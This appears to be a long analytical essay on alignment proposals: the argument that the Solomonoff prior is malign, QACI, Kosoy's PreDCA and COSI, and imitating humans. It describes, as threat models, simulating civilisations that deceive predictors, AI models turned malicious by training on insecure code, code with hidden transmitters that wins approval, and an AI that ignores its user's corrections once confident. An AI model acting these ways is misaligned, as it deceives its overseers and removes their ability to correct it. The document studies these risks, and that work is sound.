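The Solomonoff prior is a simplicity prior over all programs. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu develops an argument of Christiano's that some programs containing agents are short, which makes simulated agents a concern. Suppose we use the prior to predict text typed by a human, such as the person in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* who thinks for a year in a sealed room. Xu describes four programs that could do this. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second the whole Earth, and the third our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours.

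Program length doesn't include running time, so a program for the whole universe may be shorter than one for the Earth, whose starting conditions are more complicated. The detour through a different universe could be shorter still. Xu compares it to an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A 1,000-letter program would then take 10,000 letters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. You can type its four letters ten times each and put the ordinary program in quotes, for a total of about 1,050 characters. Nearly every long program in this language is shortest when written with exec.

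The inhabitants of the other universe could study its physics, notice how simple it is, and infer that they can affect the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. They could then choose a feature of their universe that a short program would read as its output. They would make this feature match the person's typing until an important decision depended on it, and then change it to suit their own goals. The deception adds no bits to the program, because the inhabitants come up with it themselves.

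Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a few fixed rules, to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify such a universe. The rules take about 6 bytes in a favourable programming language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at intervals. The total is 16 bytes, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. By contrast, it may take a million bytes to specify that someone is using this prior, in this programming language, to make an important decision.

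The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has shown that a pattern in a square of 64 cells can lead to intelligent life. The comparison also shows only that a universe with reasoners has a short description. Every program that fits the data has to produce the million bytes, and the argument works only if a program that gets them from the reasoners is shorter than one that describes them directly.

Xu thinks the reasoners can, because they choose which universes and decisions to target. The prior depends on the programming language, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses, so the reasoners can concentrate on universes where people use a language that makes the reasoners' own universe especially simple. Xu guesses that people use such a language in between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on the important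 decisions in those universes multiplies the reasoners' influence by between a billion and a trillion, which has the same effect as making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that sets the two programs side by side. Dai imagines two universes with the same laws of physics. One contains the real world, and in the other a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of that world and can secretly intervene in them. Each program consists of the laws, the starting conditions and an address that locates the right place. Applied to Maria, with made-up lengths in bits, the comparison looks like this:

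| | Real Maria | Simulated Marias |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Starting conditions | 500 | 520 |
| Address | 300 | 300 |
| Length of each program | 1,800 | 1,820 |
| Number of programs | 1 | 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) |
| Combined weight | 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁰ |

The simulations together have about a million times the weight of the real Maria, although each has a slightly longer program. But if their addresses were 30 bits longer, the real Maria would have about a thousand times the weight of all the simulations. Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing that this could happen if the simulations appear so late in their universe's history that specifying when takes many bits.

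### Replies to the argument

The argument requires the other universe to have simple laws, produce intelligent life fairly early and contain a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must also care about influencing universes they will never visit. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the programs that predicted interference lose their weight. Dai replies that the simulators can keep starting new simulations from the latest state of the real world.

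*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program can use it or simulate anyone else using it. A participant in the discussion answered that the reasoners inside the program only need a more efficient algorithm than the one they are trying to influence. This requirement seems modest, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

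In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger extends beyond the Solomonoff prior to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as what needs explaining, and can work out which civilisations are likely to exist in simple universes. Such an AI has to explain why it sees through this particular camera and not from inside a star. The laws of physics don't explain that, but the hypothesis that someone is simulating the camera does. Another participant suggested having the AI stop and ask for help whenever such reasoning conflicted with its ordinary motives. Kosoy answered that if it stopped at every small conflict it would never act, and if it tolerated some conflict the malign hypotheses would outweigh the others, because they explain so much more of the data.

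Another point in the prior's favour is the standard result, given in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), that its predictions become accurate with enough data from a computable source. This helps with weather forecasts, where each day's weather helps rule out wrong programs, but it offers little help with H. The designers want to know what Maria would conclude after centuries of reflection on questions she will never hear, so no data will correct a program that fits the recording but is wrong about her conclusions.

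Changing the prior may help a little. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If simulating our universe took 10¹²⁰ steps, the penalty would be only about 400 bits, far too small to make a billion-bit brain model score better than an 11,000-bit rival. A fixed limit on running time would be more effective. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one participant favoured such a limit, but another warned that it would usually exclude our own universe too. The search would then settle on whatever fast predictor it found, which might have goals of its own. Xu suggests choosing the programming language according to precise historical data, which outsiders would need a lot of computing power to simulate. This fails if some universes have enough.

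Whether these reasoners would dominate depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate. But if they exist, defining a utility function is about the worst use of the prior, because, as Xu notes, a utility function that will control the entire future is the kind of decision they would most want to influence.

### Finding a file instead of a brain

A proposal called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, looks for a computer file instead of a person. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set out the mathematics in 2023. A file has exact contents, so a formula can include them in full, and the person comes into it only as whoever answers the file. The procedure has five steps:

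1. Before anyone switches on the AI, the designers put a large file of random bits on Maria's computer. She has a fixed time, perhaps a week, to read it and write a reply. This is the interval.
2. The formula covers every computable universe, weighted by simplicity, and every program that finds the random file somewhere in one of them.
3. For each match, it replaces the random bits with a real question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.
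4. It runs the altered universe forward until Maria's reply appears.
5. It treats the reply as a piece of mathematics that gives each action a score between 0 and 1.

The formula concerns what Maria would have written if the file had contained the question. In reality, she receives gibberish, and her reply to it doesn't matter. Her hypothetical reply can call for further intervals, so that she can pass notes to other versions of herself and reflect for much longer than a week. Since the interval ends before the AI starts, the AI can't manipulate her during it.

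The file must be large and random so that no short program can contain it. A program that stores a gigabyte of random data is at least 8 billion bits long, while one that reads the data from the right computer in the right universe might be only a few thousand bits long. Christiano worried that the shortest program for brain recordings would describe the whole universe plus a location. This is useful for QACI because its definition requires both a universe and a location within it.

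Finding the file takes a pair of programs. The first splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file. The first program must find the new file when it runs on the rebuilt world. In Leake's example, the universe is the Game of Life, and the first program reads a string of bits from the pattern of living cells. Leake and Persson give more weight to pairs of programs that are short and fast, and to rebuilt worlds that share most of their past with the original. This rules out, for instance, a program that inserts the question by replacing Maria's whole planet.

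### The formula

In simplified form, the score of an action a is

S(a) = Σ(w) P(w) · Σ(m) M(m | w) · Σ(s) R(s | w, m, q′) · s(a)

- w is a hypothesis about the universe, consisting of its starting state and its laws, and P(w) is its weight under a simplicity prior.
- m is a match, meaning a way to find the random file in w and replace it. M(m | w) is the weight of the match, which depends on the length and speed of the two programs and on how well they preserve the past.
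- q′ is the question that replaces the random bits.
- s is a scoring function that the reply might define, and R(s | w, m, q′) is the share of the replies found in the altered world that define it. For each match, the shares add up to 1, so a match does not lose weight because its reply is hard to find.
- s(a) is the score that this reply gives to the action.

The AI looks for the action with the highest S(a). The formula scores actions instead of outcomes. Leake and Persson considered having it return a utility function over outcomes but saw no advantage in that.

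Suppose correct matches have 80% of the weight, and Maria's reply gives plan A a score of 0.9 and plan B a score of 0.4. The other 20% comes from false matches that treat random noise as replies and give each plan an average score of 0.5. Plan A then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and plan B scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42. The noise brings the scores closer together but leaves Maria's ranking unchanged.

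Several further conditions should make correct matches more likely. The reply must carry a signature, a long code that takes a great deal of computation to produce, so that a program can't match ordinary text or generate a reply itself. If the same program works at several moments, only the match closest in time counts. The designers also record two large sets of data, one before the random file exists and one after it but before the AI starts. These could include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code and an explanation of the whole plan. The formula looks for a universe that contains both sets, with the file in between. The programs that find the question and the reply can share information, such as how to read a laptop's memory, and this counts only once toward their complexity.

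### False matches

Leake distinguishes naive false matches, such as chance patterns that look like the file, from adversarial ones, which an agent creates on purpose. Naive matches should mostly cancel out. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, suggests asking the simulated user to compare two actions in both orders and counting the preference only if the replies agree. Random replies would fail this test about half the time.

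Adversarial matches do not cancel out. In the example, suppose the false matches give plan A a score of 0 and plan B a score of 1. Plan B wins if the false matches have more than a third of the weight. If Maria had scored the plans 0.9 and 0.85, the false matches would need less than 5%. Since a capable AI considers an enormous number of actions, an adversary will often find one that Maria rates almost as highly as her favourite.

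An adversary could be an AI that appears on Earth after the interval and fills its surroundings with signed replies of its own. The rule about closeness in time should exclude most of these replies. Leake is less sure about superintelligences elsewhere. If quantum mechanics produces many branching worlds, a distant civilisation could generate random files until it produced Maria's in some branch. Maria might also live in a world where someone launches a dangerous AI during the altered week and it writes the reply in her place. Leake lists both as open problems.

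The simulators in Dai's comparison are harder still to exclude. A civilisation that simulates our world in full will reproduce the random file, the copy of Wikipedia and the AI's code, so adding more data to the formula doesn't distinguish the real Maria from a simulated one. The simulators can then step in once the question has replaced the random bits. Leake and Persson consider replacing the simple average with a bargaining rule that gives less influence to scoring functions that threaten others, and Leake hopes that the simulated user will find a decision theory that deals with the rest. But the user can affect the result only through matches that lead to the user, so a good theory may not help if most of the weight is already on other matches. The rough sketch acknowledges this worry.

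### Computation and the demands on the first agent

No computer can evaluate the formula, since it sums over every computable universe. As with Christiano's definition, the AI only has to estimate the result. Leake argues that estimating it is less hopeless than it sounds. If someone described our universe from the beginning of time and asked whether a particular boy was more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle, we would guess his father without simulating anything. A capable AI could also make such guesses and ask people for help.

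The example shows that a question about an entire universe can have an easy answer once we know which universe and which boy it concerns. The AI has to work that out from the formula. The recorded data include a plain-language explanation of the plan and of what the random file is for, which should help and is an improvement on a definition that contains only brain recordings. However, the AI must also estimate how much weight adversarial matches have, and people have no reliable intuitions about that.

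The design also depends on a first agent that produces one action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then halts. Leake expects the command to build and start a better AI that can keep acting in the world. The first agent's only goal is to find an action with a high score, so if it could affect the world in any other way, it might seize computers to improve its estimate. The designers therefore have to isolate it so that the command is its only useful influence.

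A commenter on Leake's explanation objected that an AI under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work. They would prefer a system that is useful at modest ability and that people could make gradually more capable, stopping when it was just capable enough. Scoring actions may partly address this objection, since a weaker AI could choose a modest action, such as writing advice for human researchers. But the designers would then lose the main benefit they hoped for, a successor that solves the remaining problems. And if they run a command that builds a successor, they can't rely on its early mistakes being small, because it may be far more capable than they are from the start.

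QACI's developers work at Orthogonal, a research organisation whose launch Leake announced in *orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*. Leake's profile on the AI Alignment Forum lists Leake as its co-founder and head of research. Leake promised in *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* to keep an index of the work up to date, but the latest known posts on QACI date from 2023. It is unclear whether anyone is still developing it.

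## Inferring a utility function from the program a human runs

Under Christiano's definition, an agent's utility is whatever a simulated person concludes after long reflection, so if the reflection goes wrong, the goal is wrong too. Kosoy instead proposes treating a human as a program that the universe is running, looking for the utility function that the program serves best, and having the AI maximise it. She called the proposal PreDCA in 2022, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, points out that nobody sends the AI a score or a message about what they want, so the AI has no such channel to tamper with.

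For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI does the following:

1. It works out which programs the universe is running.
2. Among the programs that are agents, it finds its precursors, which are those that could have prevented it from existing.
3. It scores how well each precursor serves each candidate utility function.
4. It discards the hypothesis if a precursor is clearly something other than a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
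5. It picks out the humans among the remaining precursors and combines their utility functions.

The AI then looks for the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. These steps define the goal, and the AI only has to approximate them.

### Which programs the universe runs

AIXI describes the world from its own point of view, as a program that predicts its percepts. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. For such an AI, "physics changes whenever all my pixels are black" is only slightly more complex than "physics stays the same", because "all my pixels are black" is a short description of a percept. A physicist would dismiss the idea at once, because a towel covering one particular camera is a very complicated event in terms of particles and fields.

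Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* instead describes the world from the outside. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The AI looks for places in that universe where its code is running, and expects to receive the inputs that the code receives there.

An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, it checks whether the world would be different if a program had a different output. Suppose a robot moves left if a program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. Changing the output changes where the robot goes, so the universe is running the program.

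The test also picks up programs that nobody is running. Suppose a computer runs a program that checks whether a number is even. A second program, which nobody runs, checks whether the same number is odd, so its answer is always the opposite. Changing the second program's answer would change the first one's too, and with it the state of the computer, so the second program passes the test. The test therefore detects programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, whether or not it runs them, and if some of those programs are people, the test could count people nobody is running.

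An infra-Bayesian AI represents its ignorance with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over the set. Suppose the even-numbered digits of a sequence follow a rule and the odd-numbered ones follow no pattern that the AI has considered. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered digits, and if these are wrong, it may also fail to learn the rule for the even-numbered ones. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the rule without committing to specific probabilities for the odd-numbered digits. The bridge transform requires sets of distributions because with ordinary probability distributions it implies that nearly every program is always running.

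### Finding precursors and discarding simulators

An agent is a precursor if it could have prevented the AI's code from ever running. The engineer who pressed the start button is a precursor, and so are her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens that could have invaded Earth long ago.

The definition has a gap when a hypothesis already states that the engineer presses the button. Such a hypothesis doesn't specify what would happen if she didn't, so the AI can't tell that she is a precursor. To fix this, Kosoy considers vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open and are not much more complex to describe.

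Precursors matter for safety because simulators in other universes might capture a simplicity prior. If, under some hypothesis, a distant civilisation is simulating the AI and its surroundings, that civilisation is a precursor because it could have decided not to run the simulation. The AI therefore discards the hypothesis.

This works only if the AI can classify precursors correctly. It has to reject the simulators but tolerate the aliens that could have invaded, since otherwise it might discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy suggested using rough models of human brains and measures of each agent's intelligence and computing power, but had no concrete plan for the classifier. Simulators who know how the classifier works could also make themselves look human.

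### Scoring a program in bits

For a program G and a utility function U, Kosoy measures how well G serves U by

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy achieves at least as much utility as G's)

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, then g is 10 bits. She then subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U:

score = g(G | U) − K(U)

Each extra bit of score doubles the odds that U is G's utility function. The highest score across all utility functions also measures how much of an agent G is.

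Soto illustrates the penalty for length with Alice, who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "Pick red things" and "pick exactly these four things in this order" both fit what she did. Suppose the basket has 16 equally common kinds of item, four of them red, and always contains plenty of each. The table uses made-up lengths to compare the two functions for Alice's four picks and for 100 picks in which she repeats the same four 25 times.

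| Picks | Utility function | Chance that random picks do as well | g | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pick red things | 2⁻⁸ | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | Pick exactly these | 2⁻¹⁶ | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 100 | Pick red things | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| 100 | Pick exactly these | 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 400 | 25 | 375 |

After four picks, "pick red things" leads the exact list by 7 bits, which makes it 128 times as likely. After 100 picks, it is 180 bits behind. Each pick adds another choice that Alice must make correctly to match the exact list, but the list's description hardly grows, because "repeat 25 times" takes only a few more bits.

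One reader of an early summary of PreDCA raised this problem for humans. Suppose a program for Maria's brain takes 1 billion bits and her lifetime of actions takes 10 billion. If g is measured against random actions, the utility function "1 for acting exactly as this brain acts, and 0 otherwise" has a g of 10 billion and a length of about 1 billion, so it scores about 9 billion. A function that described what Maria cares about could match that score only if it determined about nine-tenths of the detail in everything she did. An AI that adopted the higher-scoring function would have no goal except to make Maria act exactly as her brain already does.

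Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) avoids this result by drawing random programs, with short ones more likely, instead of random actions. A program that carries out Alice's routine is about as long as the utility function that rewards it, so the chance of drawing the routine is at least about 2⁻²⁵. This means g is at most about 25 and the utility function's score is at most about zero. Likewise, the chance of drawing Maria's exact policy is at least about 2 to the power of minus 1 billion, so "act exactly as this brain acts" also scores about zero at best. In general, g can't be much larger than the length of the shortest program for the agent's policy, so a utility function can score well only if it is much shorter than that program.

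The objection holds for a uniform draw of actions but not for one weighted by simplicity. Weighting by simplicity also lowers the score of "pick red things". If a program that does only this is 8 bits long, the score is at most 3, however many red things Alice picks. A low score seems right, since picking red things takes little skill.

Chess is a better example of a short goal that takes a long program to achieve. Suppose the rules and the goal of winning take 1,000 bits, and the chance of drawing a program that plays as well as a particular chess engine is 2 to the power of minus 50,000. The engine then scores 49,000. A program that searches every possible continuation is also short and plays perfectly, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. If the draw includes this program, g is little more than 1,000 and the engine hardly counts as an agent. The measure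 therefore needs a prior that accounts for computing time. Kosoy calls this a frugal prior, and finding a suitable one is an open problem.

### Values, habits and beliefs

Kosoy rejects Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion, drawn from their theorem, that behaviour and simplicity alone can't reveal a person's goals. She builds into her score the assumption that people are better than random programs at getting what they want. If Maria wanted nothing, every policy would do equally well and g would be zero. If she wanted the opposite of what she seems to want, almost any random program would do better than she does, and g would be close to zero. Any utility function with a positive score ranks above both hypotheses.

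Maria's favouritism towards her friends is a harder test. Soto expects the preference for simple functions to favour real values over biases because biases are more complex, but this depends on the bias. If Maria simply approves whatever her friends send her, the habit takes about as many bits to describe in her program as in her utility function, so including it in the utility function doesn't raise the score. If she instead rewrites the selection criteria to suit her friends and steers their applications to friendly reviewers, a short clause in her utility function explains a lot of complicated behaviour, and the score rises. The measure thus tends to treat whatever a person pursues with ingenuity as one of their values, even though an alcoholic may be ingenious about hiding bottles and still wish the craving would go away.

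The AI also has to infer what a person believes. Someone who takes a useless remedy may not care about getting well, or may think the remedy works. With the 2023 version of the measure, the AI therefore infers a utility function and a set of beliefs together. It can't fully separate the two by observing behaviour, because halving the probability of an outcome and doubling its utility leaves its contribution to expected utility unchanged. Kosoy suggests recovering only the product of probability and utility.

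Even if the beliefs are known, more than one utility function may fit. She doesn't expect a unique answer for a rock, which isn't an agent, but hopes for a nearly unique one when the agent is very capable. She conjectured that if the same ideal policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, they must be equivalent in a certain technical sense. The conjecture is false as stated, but other versions may be true.

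### A user fixed in the past

Under PreDCA, the AI maximises the utility functions that its precursors had before it existed. Suppose it could give Maria a drug that made her want only paperclips. A value learner that tracked her current wishes might give her the drug, since paperclips are easy to make. The PreDCA agent still uses the utility function Maria had before it started, and she would have hated the plan then. It can't alter that earlier utility function, so it has no incentive to change what she wants now.

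Maria's program determines what she would do in every situation, including ones she never faced. If the AI can identify the program using only the past, it doesn't need to watch her future behaviour to learn her goals.

The drawback is that the AI also ignores changes of mind that people make for good reasons. If Maria comes to care about animals, the AI will take this into account only if her earlier utility function gives weight to values she might later adopt. One of Soto's requirements for the protocol is therefore that maximising the utilities of people alive now either leaves room for moral development or locks in values we would approve of.

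The AI also stops deferring to Maria once it is confident. While it is unsure which agents are its precursors or what they want, her objections are useful evidence, as the human's decision is in the off-switch game. Once it has identified her program, her order to stop is evidence only of what the program outputs in that situation, which the AI may have already predicted. It will then obey only if stopping scores well under the utility function it has inferred, so Maria can't correct a wrong function by protesting.

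Kosoy considers this one of the protocol's weaknesses and hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning will make it less serious. But she doubts that corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, is a natural enough concept to define precisely, and she is pessimistic about designs that depend on it.

### Do humans have a utility function to find?

Kosoy and Christiano had argued about this before PreDCA, when Kosoy was working on an earlier plan to infer values from behaviour. Christiano said that even his own behaviour didn't seem to fit any utility function over states of the world. A person might consist of several processes with different preferences. A person's preferences might also change over time, depend on which options are available, or conflict in ways that reflection could resolve differently from different starting points.

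Kosoy replied that the function need not describe everything people do, as long as it is a good standard for judging their choices. People call some of their choices biased or stupid, which implies a standard that those choices fail to meet. She also imagined humans meeting intelligent aliens with unfamiliar values and biases. After many generations of study with the aliens' cooperation, humans would probably come to understand what the aliens valued. She argued that if a mathematical procedure can represent the discovery of physical laws, another should be able to represent the discovery of values.

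Christiano asked what Kosoy's method would infer from a committee, where the right answer seems to be some bargain between the members. Kosoy answered that if the members cooperate efficiently, so that no other policy would help one without hurting another, the committee behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Her method would find approximately that sum.

Suppose Ana and Ben choose between three plans, which are worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, 0 to Ana and 10 to Ben, or 7 to each. They choose the third. Any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on Ana's utility, with the rest on Ben's, explains this choice. An AI now offers three better plans, worth 100 to Ana and 20 to Ben, 20 to Ana and 100 to Ben, or 70 to each. With equal weights, the compromise scores 70 and the other two plans score 60. With a weight of 0.65 on Ana, her favourite scores 72 and the compromise scores 70. Both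 weightings explain the original choice, but they select different plans now.

Kosoy pointed out that watching more decisions would narrow the range of weights. But a fixed weighted sum may still differ from a fair bargain once the options change. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, picks the plan with the highest product of the members' gains. If both members get 0 when they fail to agree, it picks the compromise in both cases. Kosoy acknowledged that Nash bargaining over the committee's own options doesn't carry over to the AI's larger set, and wasn't sure whether this was a serious flaw.

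Christiano's main objection was that she had skipped the hard part by assuming an efficient compromise, which most real committees haven't reached. If Ana and Ben quarrel and end up with a plan worth 4 to each when they could have had one worth 7 to each, no positive weights make their choice optimal. He saw no way to find the right bargain except to predict how the committee would deliberate and follow that process to its end, as his own definition does.

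Kosoy answered by modelling irrationality as a shortage of time to think. Someone in a hurry may take a homeopathic pill that they would reject after working through the evidence. If the AI's model of the person covers both situations, the most plausible utility function assigns value to recovery, and the bad choice comes from a belief that the person hadn't had time to correct. She thought this would produce the results of long deliberation without anyone having to specify a room, a computer and a time limit.

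The answer works well for mistakes about medicine, where more thought leads most people to the same conclusion. It doesn't settle Christiano's harder case, in which reflection could lead someone to either of two incompatible sets of values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returns to the dispute with an analogy. Astronomers can use the sun's centre of mass even though it isn't perfectly defined, since nobody can specify exactly which particles belong to the sun. Likewise, asking whether an AI is good for us presupposes that we have values, at least approximately. Kosoy would start with the simplest model, in which each human is a single agent, and extend it if it fails. This is a reasonable way to do research, but with a powerful optimiser, even a small error in the approximation can matter a great deal.

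Christiano also doubted that developers could train an AI to make the inference. Kosoy had suggested generating artificial agents with known utility functions, training a system to recover those functions from the agents' behaviour, and then applying it to humans. Christiano objected that the artificial agents would have to be as sophisticated as humans, and that developers would have powerful AI before they could build them. Kosoy replied that the agents need only be as complex as the AI's model of a human. Christiano answered that the AI could still tell the artificial agents from real people, just as an AI can recognise a solved Sudoku without being able to solve one as a human would.

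Another participant pointed out that mistakes would be hard to notice. We can check a prediction about what Maria will do tomorrow, but no observation directly shows that a utility function inferred from her behaviour is wrong. Kosoy suggested testing the function on simple scenarios, but acknowledged that it could still have many errors in complicated ones.

### From PreDCA to computational superimitation

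For years, the biggest problem with infra-Bayesian physicalism was a constraint called monotonicity. An agent in the framework could value a program running but could not prefer that it not run. If minds are programs, such an AI could not represent Maria's wish that no one be tortured. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) revises the framework to remove the constraint. It keeps the view that something exists if the universe carries out the right computation anywhere, in any way. Kosoy has called the solution seemingly satisfactory and renamed the framework formal computational realism.

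*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains the main statement of PreDCA's successor, which Kosoy first called physicalist superimitation and later computational superimitation (COSI). A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively. For each hypothesis, COSI identifies all the agents and then the user. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one, and otherwise infers the user's utility function. The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis by the utility function of that hypothesis's user. In an optional further step, the possible users bargain by Nash's rule, with that policy as the outcome if they fail to agree.

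COSI identifies the user by cause and effect instead of by a model of what humans are like. The AI starts up in a room with Maria, who can see everything it displays, while it watches her through a camera. Each quickly affects what the other perceives, and no other agent has such a close connection with the AI at that point. The designers have to make sure nobody else is in the room.

Trying to improve on Maria raises a difficulty that imitating her avoids. The AI could presumably infer her utility function exactly only if she were a perfect agent, and then it could not do better than she does. If she is imperfect, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefits of pursuing it more skilfully. The AI therefore needs some advantage over her. More sensors and actuators would help, but Kosoy also wants it to think better, and proposes hardware that can run computations faster than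 Maria can, or ones she can't run at all.

The defence against simulators has also changed and now relies on an unproved conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. Suppose a civilisation simulates the AI to deceive it. The AI watches Maria closely, so the simulation has to include her. If she reasons as a physicalist too, she and the AI should assign similar probabilities to her being in a simulation. The AI would then act on beliefs that Maria could share, and its goal would still be tied to her.

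Simulators might be able to use a crude copy of Maria that fools the AI but that she wouldn't recognise as herself. Kosoy would consider letting the AI accept crude copies as the user. It is also unclear whether humans reason as physicalist agents. If they don't, the conjecture doesn't apply to Maria.

COSI was still an informal outline in 2023. Kosoy planned to develop the theory of agents first, then study simplified models and gradually make their assumptions more realistic. The work continues at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought money for a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing. Kosoy also listed superimitation there as one method the group might eventually prove safe.

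A critic said he hoped Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that COSI was ready and use it to build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she did hope to build one on COSI or a descendant of it. She would first want to develop the theory much further, check its assumptions against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test it on smaller systems. Even then, she would go ahead only if other developers were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a worldwide moratorium that would bind her own group, but without one she won't promise to wait for academic consensus.

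## Copying a human, and where human-like goals would lead

Kosoy's superimitator has to work out what Maria wants before it can pursue those goals better than she could. A designer who doubts that this will work can skip the utility function and build an imitator, which only has to act as Maria would. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider the goal of doing what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. A system that achieved this would produce an outcome no worse than if the trusted human had the system's abilities.

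A designer could copy Maria in two ways. A brain emulation would reproduce the workings of her brain on a computer. A learned imitator would reproduce only her behaviour. Developers would train it on examples of what she did to predict what she would do next. The difference matters most in situations that the examples don't cover, such as an earthquake. An accurate emulation would respond as Maria would, because it contains whatever produces her response, while a learned imitator would have to extrapolate from the examples. But an emulation requires extremely detailed measurements of a brain, and it would have all of Maria's motives, including any that the designer would rather leave out.

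Training an imitator also requires a measure of success, and Taylor and colleagues describe problems with defining one. A system that tries to find out what Maria would have done might operate on her brain to get a better answer. Developers could instead train a second program to tell the imitator's answers from Maria's, and train the imitator to fool it. If the second program can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical nonsense.

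### What the model predicts and what the character wants

To predict how a text continues, a language model has to model the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David protects his own chances by giving her a lukewarm reference. Nothing in the model's training gave it a stake in who gets the job. Training rewards accurate predictions of treachery as much as accurate predictions of kindness, so an imitator of a dishonest person will itself be dishonest if it works properly.

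The training examples also affect which person the model imitates. Models trained to write code with security flaws have expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into a program is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly malicious, because writing the code then shows only that the character follows instructions.

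Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has goals besides those of the characters it simulates. The model might resemble an actor who plays a helpful assistant for private reasons, or a simulation engine that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

An older argument by Yudkowsky describes one way private goals could arise. Predicting well requires deciding what to pay attention to, so a predictor might contain a part that makes these decisions with the goal of accuracy. That part might seek control over the world, because control helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the part would have no reason to learn that it can affect the world. Until the prediction is finished, its choices have changed only the computation it belongs to. A model of those effects alone is simpler than one that also covers the outside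 world, and it explains the past equally well. This reply seems right for a system that computes a prediction in isolation, but it is less convincing for one that can run searches or programs before answering, because its choices then have visible effects outside the computation.

Cohen and Hutter also answer the argument that civilisations inside simple programs could take over a simplicity prior. They think the hypothesis that the data come from an important and exploitable world is simpler than one that adds a civilisation that chooses such worlds and imitates them. Xu's estimates imply the opposite, because Xu assumes that simple laws could produce a civilisation that works out for itself which worlds matter.

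### Exact copies and approximate ones

In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a human would have the same alignment properties as the human. By contrast, he says, a system that maximises a human's approval may find outputs that win approval for bad reasons. Suppose developers reward a system for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program solves cubes, but checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals, is much harder. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would not add a hidden transmitter, because the programmer would not add one.

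This is true almost by definition, and it means the copy is only as safe as the original would be in the same position. Yudkowsky says he would trust Christiano with enormous power, expecting him to hand it back later. Someone who doesn't share that trust has no reason to trust a perfect copy of Christiano.

How much safety an approximate copy keeps depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky compares three cases:

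- The copy behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. If we know that this is the only difference, we can be fairly confident that it won't hide transmitters in programs.
- The copy's outputs are numerically close to the original's. A small change to a program can have a large effect, so this gives little protection against a clever adversary.
- People can't tell the copy from a human in conversation. This rules out only the differences that people can detect, and a hidden transmitter is not one of them.

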